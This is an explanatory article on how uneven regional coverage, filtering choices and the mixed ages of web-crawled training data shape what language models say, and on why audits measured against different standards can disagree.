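# How regional and historical biases in web training data reach AI-generated text, and why audits miss them

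## What are a training corpus, a sampled text, a bias and an audit?

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to predict from a training corpus, a collection of text that now runs to trillions of words and consists mostly of pages copied from the web. Some countries have far more web pages than others with just as many people, and the corpus can include a page from 2009 alongside one from last year. Regional and historical biases are the effects of this uneven mix on generated text, such as rarely mentioning a country or describing a law as it stood ten years ago.

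### From web crawl to chat model

The usual starting point for a training corpus is Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that publishes a new snapshot (one dated crawl of the web) about once a month. The snapshot for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages, which are not a random sample of the internet. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trace the crawl back to a crowdsourced list of starting addresses from 2008. They also note that large crawls favour wikis, news sites and blogs, and lean heavily towards English.

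Developers seldom publish every step from snapshots to chatbot, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) began with 104 snapshots that ran to the end of 2024 and held 252.6 billion documents in total. They cut these to 9.7 billion by applying automatic rules and removing duplicates. Reading the remaining documents at one minute each would take a person about 18,000 years.

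A corpus like this is weakly curated, meaning that rules and classifiers select the documents, with little or no human reading. A quality filter, for example, is a rule or small classifier that decides which crawled documents stay. People still choose how the selection works. The Olmo team decided to keep only English pages, picked the sample texts used to train the classifier to recognize "quality", and set up the procedure for weighing topics against one another.

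The finished corpus contained 5.93 trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model predicts, either a word or part of a word. Common Crawl supplied 76.1% of the tokens, and most of the rest came from academic papers and computer code. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, trains the model on this corpus and produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, or chat model, using example answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. This stage uses far less text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. Post-training data can also come from few people. Ziems and colleagues report that Peking University hired 28 annotators for one of its preference datasets.

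The two stages overlap somewhat. Before any post-training, the Olmo team trained its base model on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, which included instructions and worked reasoning.

### Predicting and sampling

During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text from the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed a little more probable. After trillions of such steps, the probabilities roughly match how often each token follows similar text in the corpus.

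The model uses the same probabilities to write text. Suppose only three tokens can follow the prompt "The wedding took place in a", with invented probabilities of 60% for "church", 30% for "garden" and 10% for "temple". Sampling means drawing one of them at random with those odds, adding it to the text, and repeating the step for the next token. Out of a hundred stories, about sixty will have a church and about ten a temple. If the probability of "temple" fell to 5%, about half as many stories would have a temple, but no single story would look worse, because all three are good places for a wedding.

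A setting called temperature changes the tokens' probabilities before one is drawn. A low temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, so temples almost never appear, while a high temperature makes the rarer tokens more likely.

### Regional bias and the four standards

A regional bias is a systematic difference in how often, how accurately or how favourably a model writes about places and their people, judged against a stated standard. Without that standard, the term has no definite meaning. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* that anyone who claims a system has erased a group or topic must say what a better output would look like and what information the output should have reflected. For example, leaving people's nationalities out of a summary is not erasure if the original document never mentioned them.

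*WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI paper on a version of GPT-3 that could look things up online, collected 64 answers to the question "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty contained the word "America" or "American". Four focused on another named culture (one Vietnamese, one Indian and two Croatian). Eight noted that there is no standard wedding, but seven of those still included a typically Western detail. The model had a default region, meaning a place its answers reflect when the prompt names none. The paper lists the pretraining data, the search results, the contractors who trained the model and the research team as possible sources of this default, but did not establish which were responsible.

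Later tests still find a lean toward American culture, though a less uniform one. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) examined three models that rewrite a user's request before an image generator receives it. In all three, the text for the United States was closest to the text produced when no country was named. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) found that when no culture was named, metaphors for time and death were closer to the American ones than to those of some other cultures, but some comparisons for success showed the opposite.

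Suppose a chatbot asked to "describe a typical wedding" usually describes a white dress, a church and a father walking the bride down the aisle. Whether this pattern is a bias depends on which of four standards an auditor applies.

- The corpus: if most weddings in the training corpus look like this, the model has reproduced its data faithfully and passes.
- The world's population: more than half of humanity lives in Asia, where a church wedding is the exception, so the model fails.
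- The facts: the details are accurate for many American weddings. An answer that presents them as American passes, and one that presents them as true of weddings in general fails.
- The user's own locale: the answer suits a user in Ohio and misses for a user in Lahore.

The first two standards can give very different results. In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) prompted ten models with phrases such as "I live in" and recorded the probability each model assigned to each of 127 countries. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, made Canada nine times as likely as Pakistan, although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. The researchers then built a score that is zero when a model underpredicts no country by more than a factor of three, and that rises with the size of each shortfall and the share of people it affects. The same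 predictions from GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, scored 0.46 against the number of English speakers in each country, but only 0.08 against the number of times each country's name occurred in its training corpus. The team also had to choose whom to count as the population, and counted only English speakers because the models had learned from English text.

Many everyday questions have no single true answer until somebody names a place. For these questions, the facts standard, which looks like the safest of the four, becomes the locale standard. *Location Not Found* (2026) is a test built from such questions. Its Spanish part covers twenty countries and its English part covers seven, so its instructions to annotators list 18, 19 and 21 as answers in English for the legal drinking age.

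The model often has no way to know which country the user is in. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) tested seven American and Chinese models on 60 legal and administrative questions that named no country, in both English and Mandarin. Human annotators labelled which country, if any, each of the 2,520 answers was based on. Answers were more often specific to China when the question was in Mandarin, and more often American, comparative or generic when it was in English. A Mandarin speaker in Canada who asks about tenancy rules may therefore get fluent advice that applies to another country.

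Telling a model where the user lives can cause the opposite problem, making it overshoot the locale standard by mentioning the place when it is irrelevant. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) added a country to prompts for five models, on tasks that had nothing to do with place. Given Kiribati as the location and asked for a metaphor about time, one model wrote "Time is a tide in Kiribati". On open-ended questions, such references appeared in at most 0.04% of answers when the prompt gave no location, but the peak rate was between 12.2% and 31.7%, depending on the model, when it did.

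Which of the four yardsticks is right depends on the audit's purpose. An auditor who wants to learn what training did with the data needs to compare the model's text with the corpus, while one investigating a complaint about being left out needs to compare the text with the population or locale. Two audits of the same model can therefore reach opposite verdicts without either being wrong, because they use different yardsticks.

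### How often, how favourably, how accurately

The definition also covers three kinds of skew, which need separate measurements. Frequency is the simplest. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) collected 50 answers from GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, to open requests for a list of countries to consider. The countries that appeared had a median of 3.15 infant deaths per 1,000 live births, compared with 14 for those that never appeared.

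Description is what the text attributes to a place it mentions. Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), in *The silicon gaze*, put 20.3 million queries about countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods to ChatGPT. The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) quotes two of the questions, "Where are people more beautiful?" and "Which country is safer?", and reports that the answers systematically favoured wealthier, Western regions. Accuracy is separate, because an answer can be wrong without flattering or insulting anyone, as when it gives an Irish teenager the American drinking age.

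These skews can occur separately or together. For example, a country at war may appear constantly, in sentences that are accurate and grim. Euronews (2026) reports that in the Oxford study, ChatGPT tended to rank countries higher when it had more information about them. This correlation does not establish that coverage by itself raises a ranking, because well-documented countries also differ from the others in wealth and much else. The study used only English prompts.

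### Bias and fingerprint

A corpus can give generated text recognizable features unrelated to how it portrays people. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small classifier to tell whether a passage came from C4 or FineWeb, two corpora derived from Common Crawl by similar steps. The classifier was right 88% of the time, compared with 63% for two machine-learning researchers and 50% for guessing. Some of the cues are trivial. For example, text in DCLM-Baseline, another corpus in the study, very often has line breaks between sentences because of the software that extracted it.

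A pattern of this sort is a fingerprint, meaning that it identifies which dataset or model a text came from, whether or not it harms anyone. Mansour and Heckel originally wrote "bias", but changed the word because readers might take it to mean social bias, such as gender or racial bias. The two can overlap, since a corpus unusually full of American news would have a fingerprint that is also a regional skew. But identifying a fingerprint requires no standard of comparison, and a high classifier score is not evidence of unfair treatment. In the experiment, classifiers trained on the original corpora could also recognise text generated by models trained on those corpora, so patterns that people can barely detect survive training.

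### Output audits and data audits

An output audit evaluates a model by the text or probabilities it produces. The simplest kind requires only a way to question the model and enough money to ask a great many questions. Two techniques keep the volume manageable. A forced-choice probe makes the model pick from a few fixed answers, for example by asking which of two countries is safer. An LLM judge is a second language model that scores or classifies the first model's answers. The method of Schwöbel and colleagues also requires the probabilities, which many commercial chatbots do not provide.

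A data audit inspects the training corpus. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) carried out an early one on C4. They looked up the location of the servers behind 175,000 sampled pages and found 51.3% in the United States. India, with the second-largest English-speaking population, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States. Server location is a rough guide to the writer's country, because many websites rent space in data centres abroad, but web pages rarely contain better evidence. A page's language often fails to identify the country. French makes up 4.3% of the pages in a recent Common Crawl snapshot, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), but it is an official language in 27 countries, so that figure does not show how many pages come from France and how many from the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

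What an outsider can audit depends on what the developer releases:

| Release | Generated text | Probabilities | Training corpus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat service only | yes | partly or not at all | no |
| Open-weight model (finished model, no corpus) | yes | yes | no |
| Fully open model (model, corpus and code) | yes | yes | yes |

Few models belong in the last row. Ettinger and colleagues name Marin and Apertus alongside their own Olmo.

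Even with full access, the two audits leave open how a property of billions of documents becomes a tendency that no single answer shows. For example, churches may outnumber temples in the documents, but no reader would find fault with one generated sentence about a wedding in a church.

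## Whose text gets into the corpus, and what do crawling and filtering remove?

Developers discard almost everything that a crawl collects, including about 96% of the documents in Olmo 3's case. Several steps between crawl and corpus remove more text from some regions and speakers than from others, although none selects pages by country. The imbalance is usually a side effect of a rule written for another purpose.

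### Finding pages and extracting their text

Common Crawl cannot download the whole web, so it takes more pages from well-connected websites. It ranks domains, such as bbc.co.uk, by harmonic centrality, a score that is high when many other domains link to a domain directly or through a short chain of links. A newspaper in Malawi that few foreign sites link to will tend to contribute fewer pages than one in Manchester with an equally large archive.

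Nobody can count the pages a crawl missed, but finished corpora suggest how thin the coverage is. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) sorts documents from two open corpora, FineWeb (English) and FineWeb2 (other languages), into locales, which are pairs of a language and a country, such as French in Senegal. In 34% of the 5,954 locales examined, a single website supplied more than half of the sampled documents. In 83 locales, one website supplied all of them, and it was typically a multilingual portal or a content farm full of machine translation. A corpus can therefore attribute hundreds of pages to a country even though nobody there wrote them.

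A program then strips out the page code and keeps the main text. This removes most of the content from websites that communicate through pictures. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) read a sample of the pages that filters removed most often and found shops and fashion sites whose remaining text was little more than product names and specifications.

### Language identification

The next step labels each page's language, usually with a small classifier that works on short sequences of letters and returns its best guess with a confidence score. The English corpus FineWeb kept the pages that scored at least 0.65 for English, about 40% of all documents. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built a multilingual companion from the other 60%, using almost 100 snapshots from 2013 to 2024. It holds 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages.

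A language classifier can only choose among the languages it has labels for. The classifier used for several earlier corpora has 176 labels, so a page in any other language is either discarded or mislabeled. Penedo and colleagues switched to a classifier with 1,880 labels, still far fewer than the 7,000 or more languages people speak.

The confidence threshold also matters. An earlier multilingual corpus, mC4, kept only pages that scored above 0.7, whatever the language, although classifiers give lower scores to text in a language that has a close relative. To find better thresholds, Penedo and colleagues trained small models on data filtered at different thresholds. The Arabic and Russian models did best with thresholds above 0.8, but the Swahili model did best at around 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the pages labelled Swahili. Much of the removed text was probably noise or another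 language, since the model improved without it, but a threshold of 0.7 would have removed even more. FineWeb2 therefore sets each language's threshold one standard deviation below that language's median score, within a range of 0.3 to 0.9.

Filtering also removes English text written by people outside the main English-speaking countries. Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page, and used the places named on it to assign a country to 6.5 million of them. In hand checks, 91% of these labels were correct. The researchers then applied ten filters, one at a time, to one other page from each site. The filters came from the pipelines of models released up to 2023, such as GPT-3 and LLaMA.

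Four of the ten filters were language identification tools. All four gave Asian pages the lowest English scores of any continent, even after the researchers accounted for topic and length. One of the tools removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the low scores were errors, because the tools mislabelled English text that contained the names of people, products and places from elsewhere. Many other pages did mix languages, such as company pages with the same text in English and Chinese. The researchers found no significant link between a country's filter scores and its gross domestic product, so poverty does not explain the pattern. The study probably understates the losses, because it started from pages that had already passed one English test.

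### Rules, word lists and duplicates

Heuristic rules remove pages that look like junk because they are too short or repetitive, have too many symbols, or lack common English words. In the same study, a widely copied set of rules from Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. The difference between topics was larger, with the rules removing 47% of pages from women's fashion sites and 19% from legal sites. Regions differ in what their English-language websites are for, so a rule that removes many shops and manufacturers removes more text from regions where these sites are common. In Eastern Asia, 29% of the websites fell into one cluster about equipment and product quality, which several filters scored low.

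Filtering rules written for English can also fail in other languages. For example, a program must split text into words before it can measure their average length, and Chinese and Thai do not put spaces between words. Penedo and colleagues gathered word splitters for as many languages as they could, and gave each remaining language the splitter of its closest relative.

The bluntest filtering rule is a word list, which C4's developers used to discard any page containing a listed obscenity. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans use and that has its own grammar ("he be driving" means that he drives regularly). The list cut C4 from 395 million to 365 million documents, or about 8%, but cut the documents that a classifier had labelled as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604,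 or 37%. Dodge and colleagues had already reported in 2021 that the list removed this variety disproportionately.

Deduplication removes near-copies. A common method, MinHash, compares short word sequences to find clusters of similar documents, and developers then keep one document from each cluster. Text that many sites republish, such as news agency reports or articles from state media, can shrink from hundreds of copies to one. Penedo and colleagues found that the benefit of deduplication varied a lot between languages, with no clear relation to how much text a language had. Developers can also choose how many times a text counts in training by putting copies back. Penedo and colleagues did this for some texts, using the cluster sizes they had recorded, and it improved their models further.

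### Quality classifiers

Quality classifiers involve the most human judgement, because developers choose the reference set of good text that the classifier learns to distinguish from ordinary crawled pages. The classifier scores each page by how closely it resembles that set, and low-scoring pages are removed.

Lucy and colleagues compared classifiers trained on different reference sets. One classifier was trained on pages that Reddit users linked to. When the researchers kept only the top tenth of all pages by its score, they kept 32% of the pages from news sites. When they removed only the bottom tenth, they lost 20% of the pages from real-estate sites. With Wikipedia as the reference set, sites about university research and film did best. Lucy and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which Gururangan and colleagues ran a copy of GPT-3's quality filter on high school newspapers. The filter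 was more likely to pass newspapers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas.

Later filters seem to put African American Language at a similar disadvantage, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on 235,490 web texts labelled as African American Language and as many labelled as White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the texts labelled as African American Language.

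But the labels came from a classifier built on tweets. Three native speakers who had studied linguistics checked its labels on C4 texts and found features of African American Language in fewer than half of the texts. The share was 23% among the texts the classifier was most confident about. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The filter comparison used texts with high confidence scores, so some filters may have been penalizing spam rather than a dialect. The mainstream texts were also about 50% longer on average, and Lucy and colleagues had found that nearly all the classifiers they tested scored longer pages higher.

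A second experiment avoided the labelling problem by using transcripts of recorded speech. Eleven of the 16 filters scored these transcripts above both rap lyrics and tweets. But few such transcripts exist online, so Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources affects representation more than the filters do.

Filters can also change which people a corpus mentions, whoever wrote the pages. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, took five samples of about 100,000 English pages from a 2024 crawl and looked up the people named in them in Wikidata, a public database. They then applied seven filters and counted the mentions that each one removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and some ethnic minorities in Western ones. Four of the filters gave these results:

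| Share of mentions removed (%) | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality classifier, pages linked from Reddit as reference | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

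Word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women most, while quality classifiers removed mentions of men most. Some of the loss for women was intended, since the occupation the filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. Removal did not vary as consistently by origin. C4's word list removed fewer mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people of the same gender, but the Wikipedia-based classifier removed mentions of post-colonial men most.

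The gender imbalance in the raw crawl is far larger than any the word list added. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and, by the study's figures, 21.2% after C4's word list was applied. The count also includes only people with a Wikidata entry, so it leaves out nearly everyone.

Developers have since begun to repeat some pages and adjust the balance of topics, as well as discard pages. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues repeated the pages with the highest quality scores. In one example they give, they drop the bottom 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times. To set the balance of topics, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicts test scores from the mixture, and picked the mixture with the best predicted average. That mixture contains far more science, mathematics and software text than the web does. When they optimised for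 a different set of tests, they got a different mixture. Pages about village festivals therefore keep their share only if similar text raises scores on tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge.

### What filtering gains, and a test for added bias

Developers filter web text because filtering improves the models trained on it. Penedo and colleagues trained separate models in nine languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Thai, to check each part of their pipeline. Language identification, deduplication, heuristic rules and the restored copies each raised the average test score. An unfiltered corpus would include more text from every region, but much of it would be spam, error messages and repeated boilerplate.

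Filtering for quality does not make a corpus safe, though. The Wikipedia-based classifier that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested removed about 15% of all sentences but kept more than 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a quality classifier adds regional bias. Because many languages lack the annotated examples needed to train a quality classifier, the team translated about 5 million documents from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with an existing English classifier. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text, and kept the top 10% of pages in each language. For models with 1 billion parameters, the average score on nine sets of tests rose from 38.5% without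 a quality classifier to 41.4% with one.

To see whether English standards had come along with the scores, the researchers compared their adapted classifier with one trained on examples from the languages themselves. They used two tests:

- INCLUDE, which covers regional knowledge. Models trained in Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese averaged 36.0% with the adapted classifier and 35.3% with the other.
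- CulturalBench, which covers cultural knowledge. A larger multilingual model scored 61.6% with the adapted classifier and 61.4% with the other. It scored 59.3% with a version of the adapted classifier that had learned from English text only.

Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that adapting an English classifier does not in itself introduce regional or cultural bias, provided the English classifier was unbiased. That condition matters because they compared two quality classifiers. If both remove the same kind of local text, their scores will match and the comparison will not reveal the loss. A separate run across 21 languages is somewhat reassuring. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 29.1% on INCLUDE with the adapted classifier and 28.2% with no quality classifier, so the filter did not reduce the regional knowledge that INCLUDE tests.

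The CulturalBench result is weaker evidence. The model had trained on 9.5 trillion tokens before it received 63 billion filtered ones, less than 1% of the total, so the filter had little chance to improve or worsen its answers. The scores for single countries also seem to rest on very few questions. France's scores of 64.3% and 57.1%, for example, match 9 and 8 right answers out of 14.

Both tests also measure only accuracy. A model could answer every question about Japanese customs correctly and still put a church in every wedding story that names no country. Because the researchers kept the same share of pages in every language, their filter could not change the balance between languages, but it could change the balance within a language, such as between French pages from France and those from Senegal, which neither test measures.

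### What is left, region by region

FineWeb-CLaR gives the broadest account of the origins of the text left after crawling and filtering. It covers all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2, which had been filtered with heuristic rules but not with a quality classifier.

Al Ghussin and colleagues inferred each document's region from its web address alone. They first built a table of 1.3 million website names and sections from Common Crawl records dating from 2008 to 2026. For each entry they weighed up the country ending (such as .fr or .jp), markers such as "/uk/", and the language tags that came with the page, giving more weight to clues that agreed. They then checked every document's address against a fixed order of clues:

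1. An explicit setting in the address, such as "country=ca".
2. A match in the table.
3. Another country marker, as in uk.airbnb.com.
4. The country ending, except for endings such as .tv and .ai that sites all over the world use.

This method assigned a region to 26% of the documents. Counts from versions of the data with more and less English suggest that about four in five English documents have no region, compared with fewer than half of documents in other languages. American sites probably account for much of this difference, because most of them end in .com. The method also ignores country-specific language tags on .com pages, since web servers often insert them by default. British English is the largest locale in the data, with 1.33 billion documents, although Britain is unlikely to publish more English text than the United States.

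The existing labels are rough. The researchers compared samples of them with the server's location and the page's declared locale. Even for the labels they rated most reliable, the server was in the same country only 22% of the time, and the declared locale matched 41% of the time. For the weakest labels, the three sources pointed to three different countries in a third of cases. None of the three is definitive, since an Egyptian recipe in Arabic, for example, can sit on a French server under a .com address. The poor match is another reason for caution about the server locations that Dodge and colleagues used for C4.

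Even allowing for those errors, the differences are very large. Al Ghussin and colleagues report that the amount of text varies more than a hundredfold between regions. Central Asia has more people than the United Kingdom, but only about 20 million documents in English and its own main languages combined. British English alone has about 65 times as many. If most of the unlabelled pages are American, the gap between the best-covered region and the rest is wider than it appears from the labels.

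The researchers also checked whether existing tests of models cover what these regions write about. They sorted the text into 14 cultural topics, such as values, dialects and social relationships, and did the same for 277 published tests of cultural knowledge and behaviour. All 266 combinations of the 14 topics and 19 world regions had at least 50 documents, a low threshold, but 56 (21%) had no test. The Caribbean lacked tests for 11 of the 14 topics, Central America for 10, Central Asia for 7 and Middle Africa for 6.

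Gaps in the text also appear when the data is divided more finely. Chichewa in Malawi, with 546 documents, had too little text on each of the 14 topics and no tests for any of them. British English had plenty of text, but it still had no tests for 8 of the topics.

The topic labels are even less reliable than the region labels. When two human annotators had settled on a topic label, the automatic label matched it only 22% of the time. The researchers scrambled the topic labels at that error rate a thousand times. Every combination of region and topic still had enough text, but some of the detailed rankings changed.

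An audit like this can easily go wrong. In an earlier version of the analysis, the whole Caribbean appeared to have neither text nor tests because the sample contained only about one-fiftieth of the English documents. With all the English included, the Caribbean had about 70 million documents, of which only 5% were in the region's other main languages.

Pages in the same language cover different subjects in different countries, so counting languages would not have revealed any of this. The researchers measured the distance between the topic profiles of pairs of locales on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random halves of the same locale were almost always less than 0.002 apart, while Indian and American English were 0.071 apart, and Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic 0.079. A filter could therefore change what the English text in a corpus is about by replacing Indian pages with American ones, without changing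 the share of English.

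## How does a corpus that spans decades affect what a model says about the present?

The text left after crawling and filtering varies in age as well as origin, and some of it was already out of date when the crawler found it. A model trained on this text may name a former prime minister as the current one or use a country's old name, even though the corpus also contains the correct names.

### The date of a snapshot and the date of its text

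A snapshot records when a crawler downloaded a page, which can be decades after somebody wrote it. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and sorted the text by crawl date. They point out that a page crawled in 2015 may date from the 1990s. Sorting by crawl date keeps text written after the cutoff out of a model, but doesn't limit how much older text gets in.

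*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 30–40% of the addresses in Common Crawl's snapshots from March 2024 to mid-2025 were new to Common Crawl. The rest were pages it had crawled before, which may or may not have changed. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots, because removing them across the whole collection produced worse text. A page that nobody has edited for ten years can therefore enter the corpus many times.

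Deduplication can also keep an outdated page and discard the corrected one, because a filter may treat the two as duplicates. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) chose not to remove near-copies across months, partly because an updated page may differ from its predecessor in only a few key facts.

People have had less time to write about recent findings and events. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) searched the open corpus Dolma for the titles of medical reviews published since 2000. The typical number of mentions fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest.

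### How an old fact outvotes a new one

Suppose a company's founder ran it for eight years, and a successor took over two years before data collection ended. Each year, 100 new web pages name whoever is in charge, and all of them stay online unchanged. The developers use one snapshot per year and remove duplicates only within each snapshot. A page from the first year therefore appears ten times in the corpus, while a page from the last year appears once.

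| Way of counting | Pages naming the founder | Pages naming the successor | Successor's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each page once | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Each page in every snapshot that contains it | 5,200 | 300 | about 5% |

A model that matched these counts would name the successor about 5% of the time when the prompt gave no date. Doubling the coverage of the successor would raise that only to about 10%. Real corpora are usually less lopsided, because pages disappear, some are updated, and developers may give extra weight to newer sources. A prompt that mentions the current year also resembles the recent pages more closely.

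### Effective cutoffs

Developers usually publish a single cutoff date for a model's training text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed that this date can be misleading. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well various models predicted each version. They called the date of the version a model predicted best that model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

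The corpus for RedPajama, an open model, included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019. Researchers searched the corpus and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents predated 2023. Many were copies from ordinary web crawls. Even FalconRW, whose developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, had trained on old articles republished elsewhere.

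Pythia, another open model, did have an effective cutoff that matched its stated one, March 2020. Its corpus repeated the Wikipedia copy from that month three times, and a version trained without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff. The results for *New York Times* articles differed from those for Wikipedia. The models' predictions of these articles worsened in early 2020, when their crawled text ended. A news article usually stays as published, so there are few outdated versions to compete with it.

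A model with an old effective cutoff may still contain newer facts. For *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) wrote 20,148 questions whose answers had changed repeatedly since 2000. Llama 2 has a cutoff of September 2022, but it scored highest against the answers for 2019. They then trained it further on questions with their 2022 answers, without mentioning a year, and its score against the 2022 answers to other questions rose by up to 62%. They had picked training questions that the model could sometimes already answer correctly, so much of the gain probably came from making it more likely to give newer answers it had already learned.

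Newer models still show the lag. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Wikipedia test on OLMo 2 7B, which has a cutoff of December 2023, and got a date of September 2018. The article versions end in April 2023, which explains only eight months of the gap.

The same researchers also gave models the words "In [year] there" and looked for the first year in which "is", "are" or "will" became more likely than "was" or "were". For OLMo 2 7B, that year was 2024. A model can therefore switch tense at 2024 while still predicting encyclopedia text from 2018 best. Telling models it was a different year changed the year they stated in 94.6% of cases, but shifted the change of tense to match in only 1.7%. Adding today's date to a chatbot's instructions may therefore not update everything that depends on the date.

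Commercial models do not expose enough information for the Wikipedia test, so *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked them 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Part of the first drop came from the model declining more questions, 47% in the second period compared with 29% in the first. Grok 4 stayed near 1.7 until late 2024, so scores do not always decline long before the cutoff.

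### Stale answers

A model can give an outdated answer because the fact changed after its training cutoff, or because older statements outweighed newer ones in its corpus. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases using dated records. Llama 2 named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania for 2024, but Josh Shapiro had taken office after the model's cutoff. It also named Toshiba as the owner of the computer maker Dynabook for 2020, when the owner was Sharp. Ownership had changed well before the cutoff, so the cutoff does not explain this error.

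Evidence from medicine is mixed. Vladika and colleagues found 512 questions on which later reviews had changed the verdict, and eight models gave the outdated verdict on 32–41% of them. But there were only three possible verdicts, so random guessing would pick the outdated one a third of the time. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models asked about guidelines from a specified earlier year were only 25–54% as accurate as when asked about current ones. So models do not always favor older text, and they may fail to recall the old answer when a user wants it.

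A corpus that spans decades may affect recall of events less than recall of changing facts, because a new event has no earlier answer to displace. *TiEBe* (2025) found that models' recall of notable world events was fairly stable for 2015 to 2022, then dropped near their training cutoffs. However, *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested everyday knowledge in several languages and found that accuracy generally fell as the questions became more contemporary.

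Text probably becomes outdated faster in some languages than in others, but the evidence is indirect. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) compared two collections of South Slavic web text gathered two years apart. On average, 82% of the texts in the later collection were new, compared with 76% for Croatian. Wikipedia's language editions can also come to contradict each other because volunteers compile them independently (*Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables*, 2025). A correction to the English edition may therefore never reach another edition.

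The choice of crawls matters too. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a multilingual corpus for which about three quarters of the raw data, by size, came from Internet Archive crawls made between 2012 and 2020. *DHPLT* (2026) reports that the corpus's successor has far more documents from crawls made in 2020 or later. These are the dates of the crawls, and the text itself may be older.

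### Training with dates

Discarding old text is a poor general remedy. Li and colleagues trained models on 114 monthly web crawls in chronological order and tested the effect of mixing in text from earlier months. The older text helped on general web pages and mathematics but could hurt on fast-changing subjects such as the programming library PyTorch.

Further training on new crawls helps more directly, but it also makes some correct answers wrong. Öncel and colleagues tried it on six open models, and five improved on news from after their original cutoffs. For OLMo 2 7B, the answers to 25.3% of the true-or-false questions about that news changed from wrong to right, while 13.1% changed from right to wrong.

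Most work on time-stamped pretraining aims to keep later text out so that researchers can test forecasts fairly. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained separate components on two-year slices of text and switched off those whose slice ended after the date of a question. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports that date-limited models with up to 4 billion parameters approach ordinary models of similar size on common-sense reasoning and comprehension. Restricting text by date therefore need not reduce a model's ability much, but it does not teach the model to prefer the newest of several answers.

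Attaching each document's publication date during training might help models answer questions whose answers change over time, such as "Who is the president?" *MAPLE* (2026) suggests this but did not test it. The paper did find that keeping geographic details, especially web addresses, gave models a modest advantage on questions whose answers vary by place.

### Old words and the bird-names experiment

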